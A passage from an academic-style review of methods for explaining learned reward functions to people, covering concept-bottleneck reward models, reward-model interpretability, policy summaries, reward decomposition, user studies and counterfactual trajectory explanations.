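The researchers tested whether distortion predicts people's understanding and whether complexity predicts their workload. In the first task, participants planned a path across a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1. In one version, rewards fell steadily with distance from a single best square, and in the other they were random.

In the second task, participants crossed a grid to collect samples whose colours came from a set of 122. In the smooth version, a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it. In the scrambled version, the researchers divided the blue scale into eight bands and assigned rewards to the bands in no particular order, so almost identical colours could have very different rewards.

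Normally, a more complex abstraction also has less distortion, which would make the effects of complexity and distortion hard to separate. The researchers therefore generated some abstractions from irrelevant rewards. One set divided the grid into vertical strips, which became more detailed without predicting the actual reward much better. Each reward function had 15 abstractions, one for each combination of three sources and five levels of complexity, and each abstraction contained between one and eight regions.

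Each experiment had 45 participants after exclusions. They saw one abstraction for each of the two reward functions in their task. They then ranked squares or colours by value (feature ranking), showed the best path they could find (best demonstration) and filled in the workload questionnaire. The table gives the rank correlations, with statistically non-significant ones in brackets.

| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
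|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, by distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | (+0.23) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | +0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | (weak) | (+0.24) |
| Colours, scrambled | −0.40 | (weak) | (+0.18) |

Part of the link between distortion and feature ranking is probably mechanical. When a coarse abstraction gives two squares the same colour, even a perfect reader cannot order them from the map, and so scores lower.

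The link between complexity and workload was significant in only one of the four cases. It became significant in both tasks when the researchers combined each person's two answers and accounted for some people consistently reporting more workload than others.

In the colour task, even the combined analysis found no significant link between distortion and best demonstration (p = 0.12). The researchers offer two reasons. First, some participants found the best path by luck even when the abstraction was uninformative, which weakened any relationship with distortion. Second, the abstraction in the grid task coloured the squares that people had to cross, while in the colour task people had to read each colour's value from a chart and apply it to a separate grid.

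The workload results suggest that this extra step took considerable effort. In the grid task, the fitted workload was 79.8 points for an abstraction with no information, plus 33.5 for each bit of complexity. In the colour task, it was 156.2 points plus 39.4 per bit. People therefore reported about as much workload for an abstraction with no information in the colour task as for one with more than two bits in the grid task. The tasks differed in other ways and had different participants, but displaying the reward where people will use it may reduce workload more than removing detail does.

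The researchers also caution that workload may not keep falling as explanations get simpler, because an extremely simple one could be harder to interpret. Their exact method for finding groups may not scale to larger problems.

### Reward models built from named concepts

The weights of the reward models used to train language models can be listed in full, but nobody can interpret them. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined Skywork-Reward, which converts a prompt and a response into 4,096 internal numbers. Its final step multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights describe this step exactly, but the internal numbers have no names.

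Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, instead build a reward model that has to pass its judgement through ten named concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For a prompt x and a response y, the score is

r(x, y) = w(x)·c(x, y)

One part of the model gives the response a score c for each concept, with an estimate of its own uncertainty. Another part reads the prompt and sets the weights w.

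Suppose the weights for a factual question are 2 for correctness, 1 for helpfulness, −0.5 for verbosity and zero for the rest. Response A scores 0.5 higher than response B on correctness, 0.2 lower on helpfulness and 1.0 higher on verbosity. The difference in reward is (2 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.2) − (0.5 × 1.0) = 0.3, which gives A a 57% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry model. A person can see that the verbosity penalty removed more than half of A's advantage. If they think verbosity shouldn't matter here and set its weight to zero, the difference rises to 0.8 and the probability to 69%.

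The weights depend on the prompt, so this list is a local explanation. The model may give verbosity a different weight when the prompt asks for a story, so checking the weights for one prompt does not verify them for others.

### Choosing which concept labels to request

The model learns what the concepts mean from labels, each recording which of two responses is better on one concept, such as coherence. Labelling every pair on all ten concepts would take ten answers per pair in addition to the overall preference. Laguna and colleagues collect fewer labels by training the model on an initial set, using it to select the most useful pairs and concepts to label next, and then retraining it and repeating the process. In their experiments, each round added 320 labels.

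The best selection rule used expected information gain:

gain = H(E[p]) − E[H(p)]

Here p is the predicted probability that the first response is better on the concept, E is an average over plausible versions of the model, and H is the entropy in bits. The first term is the model's total uncertainty about the label, and the second is the part that would remain even if we knew which version was right. Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.

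If every version predicts 50%, both terms equal 1 bit and the gain is zero. The versions make the same prediction, so seeing the label would not help choose between them. If half the versions predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is also 50% and the first term is 1 bit. But each version is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The rule therefore selects labels on which plausible models disagree, like the committee of candidates that Seung and colleagues used to choose questions.

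Laguna and colleagues compared this rule with three others on UltraFeedback, a data set of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. The first chose labels at random, the second chose the concepts whose predicted difference between the two responses was most uncertain, and the third combined this uncertainty with the concept's influence on the reward. Over five runs, expected information gain improved the accuracy of the concept predictions fastest, the combined rule came second, and uncertainty alone made little difference.

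All four rules led to similar accuracy in predicting which response was preferred, so by that measure none was better than random selection. The only gain was in needing fewer labels to make the explanation accurate.

The saving also depended on the language model that supplied the internal representation of the text. The main experiments used LLaMA-2 7B, which predates UltraFeedback. With LLaMA-3-8B, which was probably trained on that data set, the representation already correlated strongly with the concepts, and further labels brought little or no improvement.

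GPT-4o compared the responses on each concept, and the researchers calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of its answers, so no person supplied any of these labels. The ten concepts were certain to account for the preferences, apart from errors in learning them. Real preferences may depend on something outside the list, such as humour. A model restricted to the ten concepts would then either predict those preferences badly or encode the missing information in a concept with a different name. Laguna and colleagues note that concept bottleneck models are prone to this leakage of information.

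### Do named concepts drive the score?

A named concept helps correct a reward only if changing the concept changes the score as its name suggests. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses a benchmark, MRMBench, to test how well reward models' internal representations capture six dimensions of preference. Finding a concept in a representation shows that the information is available, but the score may not depend on it.

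Nadaf measured how concepts affect the score in two reward models. Skywork-Reward outputs a single score, while ArmoRM predicts 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, much as a concept bottleneck model does. For each of six concepts, Nadaf used contrasting responses to find a direction in the model's internal state. Nadaf then measured the alignment, which is the cosine between this direction and the weights of the final scoring step, and the slope, which is how much the score changes after adding one unit of the concept to the internal state.

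Skywork-Reward gives much larger scores than ArmoRM. On pairs of responses that differ in helpfulness, the average gap between the preferred and rejected response is 6.4 points in Skywork-Reward and 0.08 in ArmoRM, so the percentages in this table express each slope as a share of the model's own average gap.

| Concept | Skywork-Reward: alignment | Skywork-Reward: slope | ArmoRM: alignment | ArmoRM: slope |
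|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 (16%) | 0.074 | +0.0034 (4%) |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 (14%) | −0.052 | −0.0032 (−4%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 (13%) | 0.080 | +0.0079 (10%) |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 (13%) | 0.047 | +0.0040 (5%) |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 (12%) | 0.062 | +0.0063 (8%) |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 (11%) | 0.080 | +0.0063 (8%) |

For Skywork-Reward, the directions named after agreeing with the user and writing at length raise the score more than the one named after helpfulness. This would be worrying if the six directions isolated the concepts they are named after, but they probably share some general property that the model rewards, such as fluency. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet their directions raise the score by similar amounts.

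Tests on actual responses also conflict with the table. When Nadaf compared confident and less confident versions of a response, Skywork-Reward scored the less confident ones higher, and it strongly penalised flattery. These tests are weak evidence because they used only two pairs of responses per trait, but they do not support the idea that the directions capture confidence and agreement.

The slopes add less evidence than they seem to. In Skywork-Reward, every slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment. This is expected when the concept is added close to the final step, where the score is a weighted sum and the change follows from the alignment by arithmetic. Changing the text of the response would be an independent test.

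Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward does not align clearly with any single concept. Its slopes are about 1% of Skywork-Reward's, mostly because the two models' scores are on different scales. The effect of helpfulness, as a share of the typical gap, is similar in both models. The method may also partly explain ArmoRM's low alignments. ArmoRM weights its objectives differently for each prompt, so it has no single set of final weights, and Nadaf's software uses the plain average of the 19 objectives by default.

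Nadaf's main finding is that the parts of the network that contribute most to the score are not necessarily the most important. Each model has 64 of these parts, two in each of 32 layers, and its score is exactly the sum of their contributions plus two fixed or input-based terms. Nadaf replaced each part's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one and recorded how far the score changed. The correlation between the ranking by contribution and the ranking by score change, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, averaged −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM, over three pairs of responses in each.

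In the Skywork-Reward test on helpfulness, the largest contributions came from the last three layers, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. Replacing the output of these parts barely changed the score, whereas replacing the output of one part of the first layer changed it by 30 points. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy: other parts can compensate for a late layer, but every later layer depends on the first. The large effect in the first layer therefore doesn't mean that the layer judges helpfulness. Replacement measures a part's causal effect rather than its contribution, and is far slower, at about 30 minutes per pair against 10 seconds.

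This gap disappears at the final step of a concept bottleneck model. The reward depends only on the concept scores and their weights, so raising a score by one unit changes the reward by exactly that concept's weight. The uncertainty is in the earlier step, where the network turns text into concept scores. A tester could check that step by padding a response with repetition and seeing whether its helpfulness score rises. If it does, the weight labelled "helpfulness" is partly a weight on length, and a person who raises it to get more helpful answers will also get longer ones.

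## Showing behaviour: demonstrations, summaries and decomposed rewards

Weights and named concepts only help a person who understands the names. An agent can instead show its behaviour and let the person infer its reward. The person then faces the same ambiguity the agent faced when it inferred a reward from people's behaviour. How much the person learns depends mostly on which scenes the agent shows.

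### Scenes that separate the candidates

Suppose the self-driving car has learned the intended reward, R3, and a viewer considers R1 to R4 equally likely. To identify R3, the viewer needs to see the same scenes that were missing from the car's training data. A clip of the car stopping for an owner with dogs gives no information. A clip of it stopping for a lone dog gives 1 bit, and a clip of it driving past a plastic bag then gives the remaining bit. A clip with a lone pedestrian would give only 0.42 bits, and it would add nothing after the lone dog clip.

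The car can produce these clips in a simulator, without using a real dog, but someone has to make sure that the simulator includes lone dogs.

Demonstrations can also show how large a weight is. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a robot that loses 1 point for each action and 3 points for crossing mud. When the robot takes two extra actions to avoid the mud, a viewer who considers the direct route can infer that the mud penalty is at least 2 points. If the robot then crosses the mud where a detour would take four extra actions, the viewer can infer that the penalty is between 2 and 4 points.

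In principle, one optimal demonstration ranks the chosen route above every other route, and each of these comparisons constrains the reward weights just as a ranking of two trajectories does. But the viewer learns only from the alternatives they think of, unless the agent shows an alternative trajectory beside its own.

### Choosing scenes for a viewer who makes mistakes

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a way for a simulated car to choose which examples of its driving to show. The car's reward has five features, including its distance from other cars, its acceleration and how much it turns. Each of the 21,216 possible scenes has one other car, but in most of them the two cars never interact. These scenes reveal little about the reward, because a cautious car and an aggressive one both stay in their lane at the speed limit when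 the road is clear.

The method assumes that the viewer uses Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about the weights θ after seeing the car's trajectory ξ in each scene. It selects up to ten scenes one at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the probability the viewer would assign to the car's true weights. The choice depends on P(ξ | θ), which describes how the viewer judges whether a trajectory fits a set of weights.

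An exact viewer eliminates every θ under which some other trajectory would have been better. For this viewer, the method selected a single scene, because every rival set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different path there. People cannot see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues modelled approximate viewers, who consider the distance d between the trajectory shown and the best trajectory under θ. One type of viewer eliminates θ only if d exceeds a threshold. Another type keeps every θ but scales its probability by exp(−λd), where λ sets how quickly the probability falls as d grows. They measured distance by reward, by physical position or by strategy, such as merging in front of another car or behind it.

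The researchers tested the exact model and five approximate ones on 161 people, after excluding 30 who failed an attention check. Participants watched scenes selected by one model, then picked the car's trajectory from four options in each of six new situations. Their score was their confidence from 1 to 7, counted as negative if the answer was wrong. The best approximate model used physical distance with a threshold, and participants who watched its scenes scored higher than those who watched the exact model's (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The researchers picked the best of the five after seeing the scores, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

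Showing a variety of strategies improved scores, but showing more scenes did not (r = 0.03). People who saw the car merge in front of others, but never behind, tended to assume that it always merged in front. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging. The researchers then added scenes to cover every strategy. The best model then did significantly better than a random selection of eight scenes (p = 0.049), which it had not done without the added scenes (p = 0.23).

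In the dog example, someone who sees only clips of the car stopping may make the same mistake and conclude that it stops for everything, as it would under R4. The plastic bag clip corrects this by showing the car driving on.

### Summaries of high-stakes moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the simpler rule already mentioned for policy summaries, which needs neither a list of rival rewards nor a model of the viewer. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

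I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps short clips around the states with the highest importance, I(s). A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so that near-identical clips don't fill the summary.

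Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. Participants watched five clips of each of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. Among 40 participants, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were about five times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips. These experiments measured whether people could recognise skill, which is different from identifying a reward because a skilful agent may be pursuing the wrong goal.

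HIGHLIGHTS also relies on the agent's own estimates of which states are important. Amir and Amir note that a poor agent may fail to recognise states that people consider important. The next table applies the formula to the self-driving car, using the invented weights from the first section and counting only the immediate reward.

| Learned reward | Owner with dogs | Lone dog | Lone pedestrian | Plastic bag |
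|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (ignores dogs) | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| R2 (pedestrians with dogs only) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R3 (intended) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| R4 (every object) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the car has learned R4, a varied summary could show it braking for a plastic bag, and the viewer would notice the error. If it has learned R1, the lone dog has an importance of only 1, so a short summary would leave out the scene that reveals the fault. HIGHLIGHTS is therefore better at exposing things the agent wrongly reacts to than things it wrongly ignores. Huang and colleagues' method would include the lone dog if the scene and the rival rewards were both available, because driving past the dog distinguishes R1 from R3 and R4.

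### Viewers who copy instead of inferring

Huang and colleagues assume that both exact and approximate viewers infer a reward. Real viewers may instead predict that the agent will do whatever it did in the most similar scene. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared summaries built for these two kinds of viewer. The first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward and then plans with it, while the second uses imitation learning to link situations directly to actions.

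The researchers first used computer programs as viewers. In a simulated HIV treatment task, the programs predicted 67% to 78% of the agent's actions correctly when the summary matched their method of inference, and 33% when it did not. In a grid navigation task, they predicted 78% to 100% correctly with a matching summary and 11% to 22% without one.

The summaries were then given to 147 people, who each predicted nine actions in one of the tasks. In the HIV task, 78% described some form of imitation and only one person described inferring a goal. Participants averaged 45% accuracy with the summary built for imitation and 33% with the one built for reward inference, against 25% for guessing. In the grid task, the type of summary made no difference (38% and 37%), but the 20 people who described reasoning about rewards averaged 66%, and the 11 who described imitation averaged 27%.

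A summary built for the wrong kind of viewer can therefore be less useful, though the effect was much weaker in people than in programs. Imitation is a problem when the aim is to explain a reward, even if the viewer's predictions are good. For example, someone who has learned only that the car stops for owners with dogs has no principled way to predict what it will do when a dog is alone.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) found more reasoning about rewards in two simple grid tasks. Participants watched demonstrations and took tests during the lesson. One group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained their reasoning, and a third corrected a wrong path and explained the error. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and only two mainly copied earlier examples. The group that only predicted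 paths generally did better on later tests, but the other groups had at most four members each.

The test format had no significant effect on the scores of the 39 participants immediately after the lesson, or of the 30 who returned about a day later. Narayan suggests that explaining and correcting errors helped people remember the policy, but the differences in retention were not significant.

An agent can also test its viewer instead of assuming how they reason. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses a particle filter, which represents the viewer's possible beliefs as a large set of guesses about the reward weights. Each demonstration makes the guesses that fit it more likely. The viewer then predicts the robot's path in a new scene, and the robot uses their answer to update the guesses and choose its next demonstration.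 In a user study, this method reduced the regret of people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline.

Written rules also describe behaviour, and they spare people from having to generalise from clips. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two kinds of decision tree for an agent in a maze. Complete trees gave the action for every state, while contrastive trees gave only the differences from a policy that participants had memorised. Complete trees generally worked better when they were no larger than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were larger. Complete rules would cover the lone dog and the plastic bag, but they still describe actions, and several rewards may lead to the same actions.

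### Splitting the expected reward

Reward decomposition adds the agent's reasons to its behaviour. The designers divide the reward into components, and the agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each component c. It chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Researchers usually display the components as a set of bars for each action. The table lists the components for the car when an owner with dogs is ahead, again counting only the immediate reward.

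| Action | Pedestrian | Dog | Both together | Object | Lost time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on, under R1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Drive on, under R3 | −10 | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Stop, under either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The car stops under both rewards and the totals are the same, so a plain clip could not distinguish the two rewards. The reward components can, even in this familiar scene. However, they cannot distinguish R3 from R4, because no harmless object is present and the component for harmless objects is zero under both. As with the contributions in the section on feature attributions, a feature's weight shows only if the feature occurs in the scene or in the future the agent expects.

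The bars also combine what the agent values with what it expects to happen. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a Pac-Man agent that received 1 point for a normal pill and at least 20 for a ghost. It still focused on normal pills because the maze contains so many. If such an agent expected to eat 60 more pills and one ghost worth 20 points, its bars would show 60 for pills and 20 for ghosts. A person who read the bars as weights would wrongly conclude that the agent values a pill more than a ghost.

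*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each component by when the agent expects to receive it. This would distinguish a steady stream of small rewards from a single large one.

Decomposition requires components that people can understand. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite a reward function's code so that it returns several named components instead of one number. This works if a programmer wrote the reward, but a reward network learned from rankings may have only a single output, with no code that lists its components.

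### What people learned from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, and before each one they predicted which of four areas it would attack. Depending on their group, they also saw reward bars for six components, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

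People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across the four groups, the benefit of reward bars was significant (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was only marginally significant (p = 0.086).

The explanations did not consistently improve predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Having both also added more time than the sum of what each added alone, and the group with both accounted for 63% of the timeouts.

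The bars did help eight participants find a real fault that nobody without the bars reported. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit allies, and its estimates still included those accidents after the random actions stopped. The fault was in the agent's predictions, so correcting the reward would not have fixed it.

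Septon and colleagues tested whether reward bars and summaries work better together. They trained agents with different priorities, and participants judged which of two reward components each agent valued more, or whether it valued them equally. One group saw HIGHLIGHTS videos and another saw videos of randomly sampled moments, which mostly show common situations. Two other groups saw still images with reward bars, taken from the same two kinds of summary. After screening, 127 people took part in a highway driving study and 159 in a Pac-Man study.

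Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS videos beat the randomly sampled ones only in Pac-Man, and adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars gave no significant overall benefit. It may have helped when priorities were close. For a driving agent that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the success rates were:

| | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
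| Video without reward bars | 18% | 26% |
| Still images with reward bars | 44% | 55% |

With three possible answers, guessing would give about 33%. The confidence intervals for 44% and 55% overlap, so the advantage of the combination is uncertain.

The highway study provides better evidence that bars can communicate a reward, because its correct answers came from the reward settings. In the Pac-Man study, the researchers determined each agent's priorities partly from the same estimates the bars displayed, which favoured the bars. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that decomposition may have suited their task too well.

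### Identifying the reward from an explanation

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people can tell which reward an agent was trained on. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and tried to identify the agent's goal four times with each.

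| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Only the video raised accuracy clearly above this for every goal, and people who saw it still often confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, more people thought it was after energy pills and ghosts (46 answers) than chose correctly (41). The expected rewards helped mainly with the goal of losing a life, the only one with negative rewards, and left accuracy close to chance for the other three.

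People could not judge how well they had understood. They rated the video and the sentence almost equally, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. When they were very confident in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. A tester's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have identified the reward.

### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

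All the user studies above measured only understanding. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) did the same, and its 20 participants answered questions about teams of agents more accurately when given a new kind of summary. None of the participants in any of these studies used what they learned to improve a reward.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) came closer by letting people correct an agent and then judge the result. The 280 participants guided an agent through a grid with lava and coloured balls, knowing how many points each was worth. In each of five rounds, they marked the actions they would have changed, and the system then proposed whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched all their corrections so far.

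Some participants received the new policy automatically. The others chose between the old and new policies after watching them side by side on the grid they had just corrected, a random grid, or a grid where the two policies' scores differed most. Of the automatic updates, 65% improved average performance over 18 test grids.

When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the grid they had corrected. A grid that someone has corrected can show that the agent has fixed a particular mistake, but not that it makes new mistakes elsewhere. Yet people who saw the grid they had corrected felt more strongly that the explanation showed how their feedback had changed the agent.

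Choosing better updates also led to better agents. The final agents averaged 9.77 points with the most contrasting grids, 9.02 with random grids and 8.11 with automatic updates. The comparison with random grids is fairer, because people in the automatic group could not reject a bad update.

The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the system used the intended reward to find the grids where the scores differed most. An agent that is still learning this reward would need another way to choose grids, such as picking those where the old and new policies take different actions.

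The study measured better behaviour under the intended reward, but the agent never learned a reward function. Merker and colleagues did measure the learned reward. They compared a clip of a robot's current behaviour with a sentence about its uncertainty by training a new reward on the demonstrations people gave after each.

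## Explaining a score by what would have changed it

A counterfactual explanation shows how a reward function scores a case and a changed version of it. Someone who sees only a clip of an agent's behaviour has to imagine what else the agent could have done and how the reward function would have scored it.

### Why a contrast can isolate a cause

A score sums up everything about a situation. A drive that scores 4 may owe this to its speed, its smoothness or its distance from other cars. For a linear reward, comparing two drives removes whatever they have in common:

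R(τ₂) − R(τ₁) = w·(Φ(τ₂) − Φ(τ₁))

Here Φ(τ) is the sum of the features along trajectory τ. A feature with the same total in both drives cancels out, whatever its weight. If only one feature differs, its weight is the difference in score divided by the difference in that feature. A ranking of the two drives would give only the sign of the difference in score, not its size. A gradient explanation gives the effect of a very small change, while a counterfactual can show the effect of a large one, such as stepping onto lava.

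Whether this kind of explanation reveals an error in the reward depends on which change it shows. Under the intended reward R3, the self-driving car from the first section scores −10 for driving on when an owner with dogs is ahead. Without the dogs it would still score −10, because the owner alone is reason enough to stop. R1, which ignores dogs, gives the same two scores, so this comparison can't reveal its error. Removing the owner instead does reveal it, because R3 still gives −10 but R1 gives 0. When either of two causes is enough to produce a score, removing one doesn't change the score, and a person who sees only that comparison may wrongly conclude that the removed cause doesn't matter.

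### Two drives that differ in a swerve

In the example by Wehner and colleagues, swerving towards the other lane instead of driving straight lowers a car's score from 4 to 2. The swerve changes several things at once, so the gap has more than one possible explanation. The table lists four and adds an invented third drive, in which the car swerves towards the kerb.

| What the reward function might penalise | Straight | Swerve towards other lane | Swerve towards kerb |
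|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the wheel (2 points) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Being close to the other lane (2 points) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both (1 point each) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Leaving the middle of its own lane (2 points) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The third drive would show whether the other lane matters, but it cannot separate the effect of turning the wheel from that of leaving the middle of the lane. Separating them would require a drive in which the car starts off-centre and goes straight. The original pair also gives no information about anything the two drives share. If both cars kept to the same speed and met no dogs, a person can't tell from the pair how the reward function treats speeding or dogs.

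### What makes a good pair of trajectories

Wehner and colleagues generate such pairs automatically. The original is part of a trajectory from a policy trained on the learned reward. The counterfactual starts in the same state but contains different actions. The explanation shows both with their average reward per step, so a longer trajectory does not score higher just for being longer.

They could have changed single states instead, as in the example of removing the owner, but an edited state may be unreachable by any sequence of actions, and a single state cannot show behaviour that takes several steps. The drawback of their choice is that it varies only the agent's actions. If dogs always appear with their owners in the simulator, no steering or braking will produce the lone dog that would expose R1.

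Many counterfactuals are possible for each original, so the method needs a way to choose. From earlier research on explanations, Wehner and colleagues took six criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Size of the difference between the two average rewards | Large |
| Proximity | Distance between the two trajectories | Small |
| Diversity | Difference from earlier explanations in length, starting time and whether the counterfactual scored higher or lower than the original | Large |
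| State importance | How strongly the policy favours some actions over others in the starting state | Large |
| Realisticness | Average reward of the counterfactual minus that of the original | Large |
| Sparsity | Combined length of the two trajectories | Small |

The method measures the proximity of two trajectories by matching each step of one with the closest step of the other and averaging the distances. It does this in both directions and takes the larger average. In the test environment, the distance between two steps is 1.5 times the number of squares between the agent's positions, plus 0.5 if the actions differ, plus a term for differences in where other people are.

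State importance is the negative entropy of the policy's choice, Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). A policy that picks between two actions at random has a value of −1 bit, and one that picks the same action 99% of the time has a value of −0.08. (The paper prints the formula with a minus sign in front, which would favour states where the policy is undecided.)

Realisticness is based on the idea that a policy trained on the reward would tend towards high-scoring behaviour, so it might really produce a counterfactual with a high score. This criterion can conflict with the others. The swerving car has a validity of 2 but a realisticness of −2. A counterfactual that scored 6 would have the same validity and a realisticness of +2, but it would have to outscore a policy that was already optimising for the highest score.

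The method rescales each criterion to between 0 and 1, then takes a weighted sum to get the pair's quality value. Since different people may need different explanations, Wehner and colleagues propose a calibration phase that tries many random sets of weights and keeps the one whose explanations a particular user learns the most from.

### Two search algorithms

Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization (MCTO) adapts a tree search that game-playing programs use to choose moves. From a starting state, it repeatedly picks a promising sequence of actions, extends it by one action and completes it with random ones. It then uses the quality value of the finished pair to update its estimate for that sequence. After ten repetitions, the algorithm commits to the best next action and continues from there. It can end the trajectory at any point, and it skips actions that the policy would take less than 0.3%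 of the time.

Deviate and Continue (DaC), the simpler algorithm, takes three actions that each lead to a different state from the original, then follows the agent's policy, with a 55% chance of ending at each further step. Both algorithms try every state in the original trajectory as a starting point and keep the pair with the highest quality value. A baseline picks a starting state and all actions at random.

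The test environment was a small grid representing a burning building. An agent received 10 points for each of seven people it rescued and 1 point for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. Wehner and colleagues trained a policy on this reward, recorded 1,000 of its trajectories and used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a new reward function from them. The explanations describe the learned function.

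| | MCTO | DaC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality value | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Average starting step (out of 75) | 21 | 20 | 43 |

MCTO found the best pairs but took about four hours to produce 1,000. Both search algorithms favoured the early part of a run, when rewards fluctuated most.

### A neural network in place of a person

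To test whether the explanations were informative, Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network on them in place of a human reader. For each trajectory, the network received 46 hand-made features, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the nearest person. It learned from 800 pairs to predict each trajectory's average reward and the difference between the two. The researchers compared its predictions with the learned reward function's values on 600 unseen pairs, 200 from each algorithm.

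Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, a thesis on the same experiments, gives the correlations:

| What the network predicts | MCTO | DaC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of each trajectory | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Difference between the two | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.60 means the predictions account for about 36% of the variation in the rewards. Wehner reports correlations of at least 0.95 for all three algorithms when the unseen pairs came from the same algorithm as the training pairs. The networks therefore learned to score the kind of situation they were trained on, and only part of this carried over to other situations.

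The mixed test may also make the two search algorithms look better than they are. Their pairs are similar, both short and early, and make up two thirds of the test set, so the test contained fewer unfamiliar situations for a network trained on either kind than for one trained on random pairs. All the networks were trained on pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether a network learns more from a pair than from two unrelated trajectories. Wehner speculates that it does, because the same criteria tended to help with both kinds of prediction.

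### Which criteria mattered, and to whom

Wehner and colleagues generated explanations with 30 random sets of weights and checked which weights went with better predictions. Validity mattered most, which they suggest is because larger differences in reward gave the network more to learn from. Realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance correlated moderately with the network's performance, while sparsity had almost no correlation or a slightly negative one.

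The single best set of weights had 0.98 for both validity and proximity, 0.85 for sparsity and only 0.30 for realisticness. They note that with 30 sets and six weights, the high value for sparsity may be a fluke.

The results also changed when the researchers replaced the neural network learner with a linear model. DaC's explanations became more informative than MCTO's, and realisticness became the most important criterion for MCTO. The linear model predicted poorly, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.4, so this is weak evidence about the algorithms, but it does suggest that the best explanation depends on the learner.

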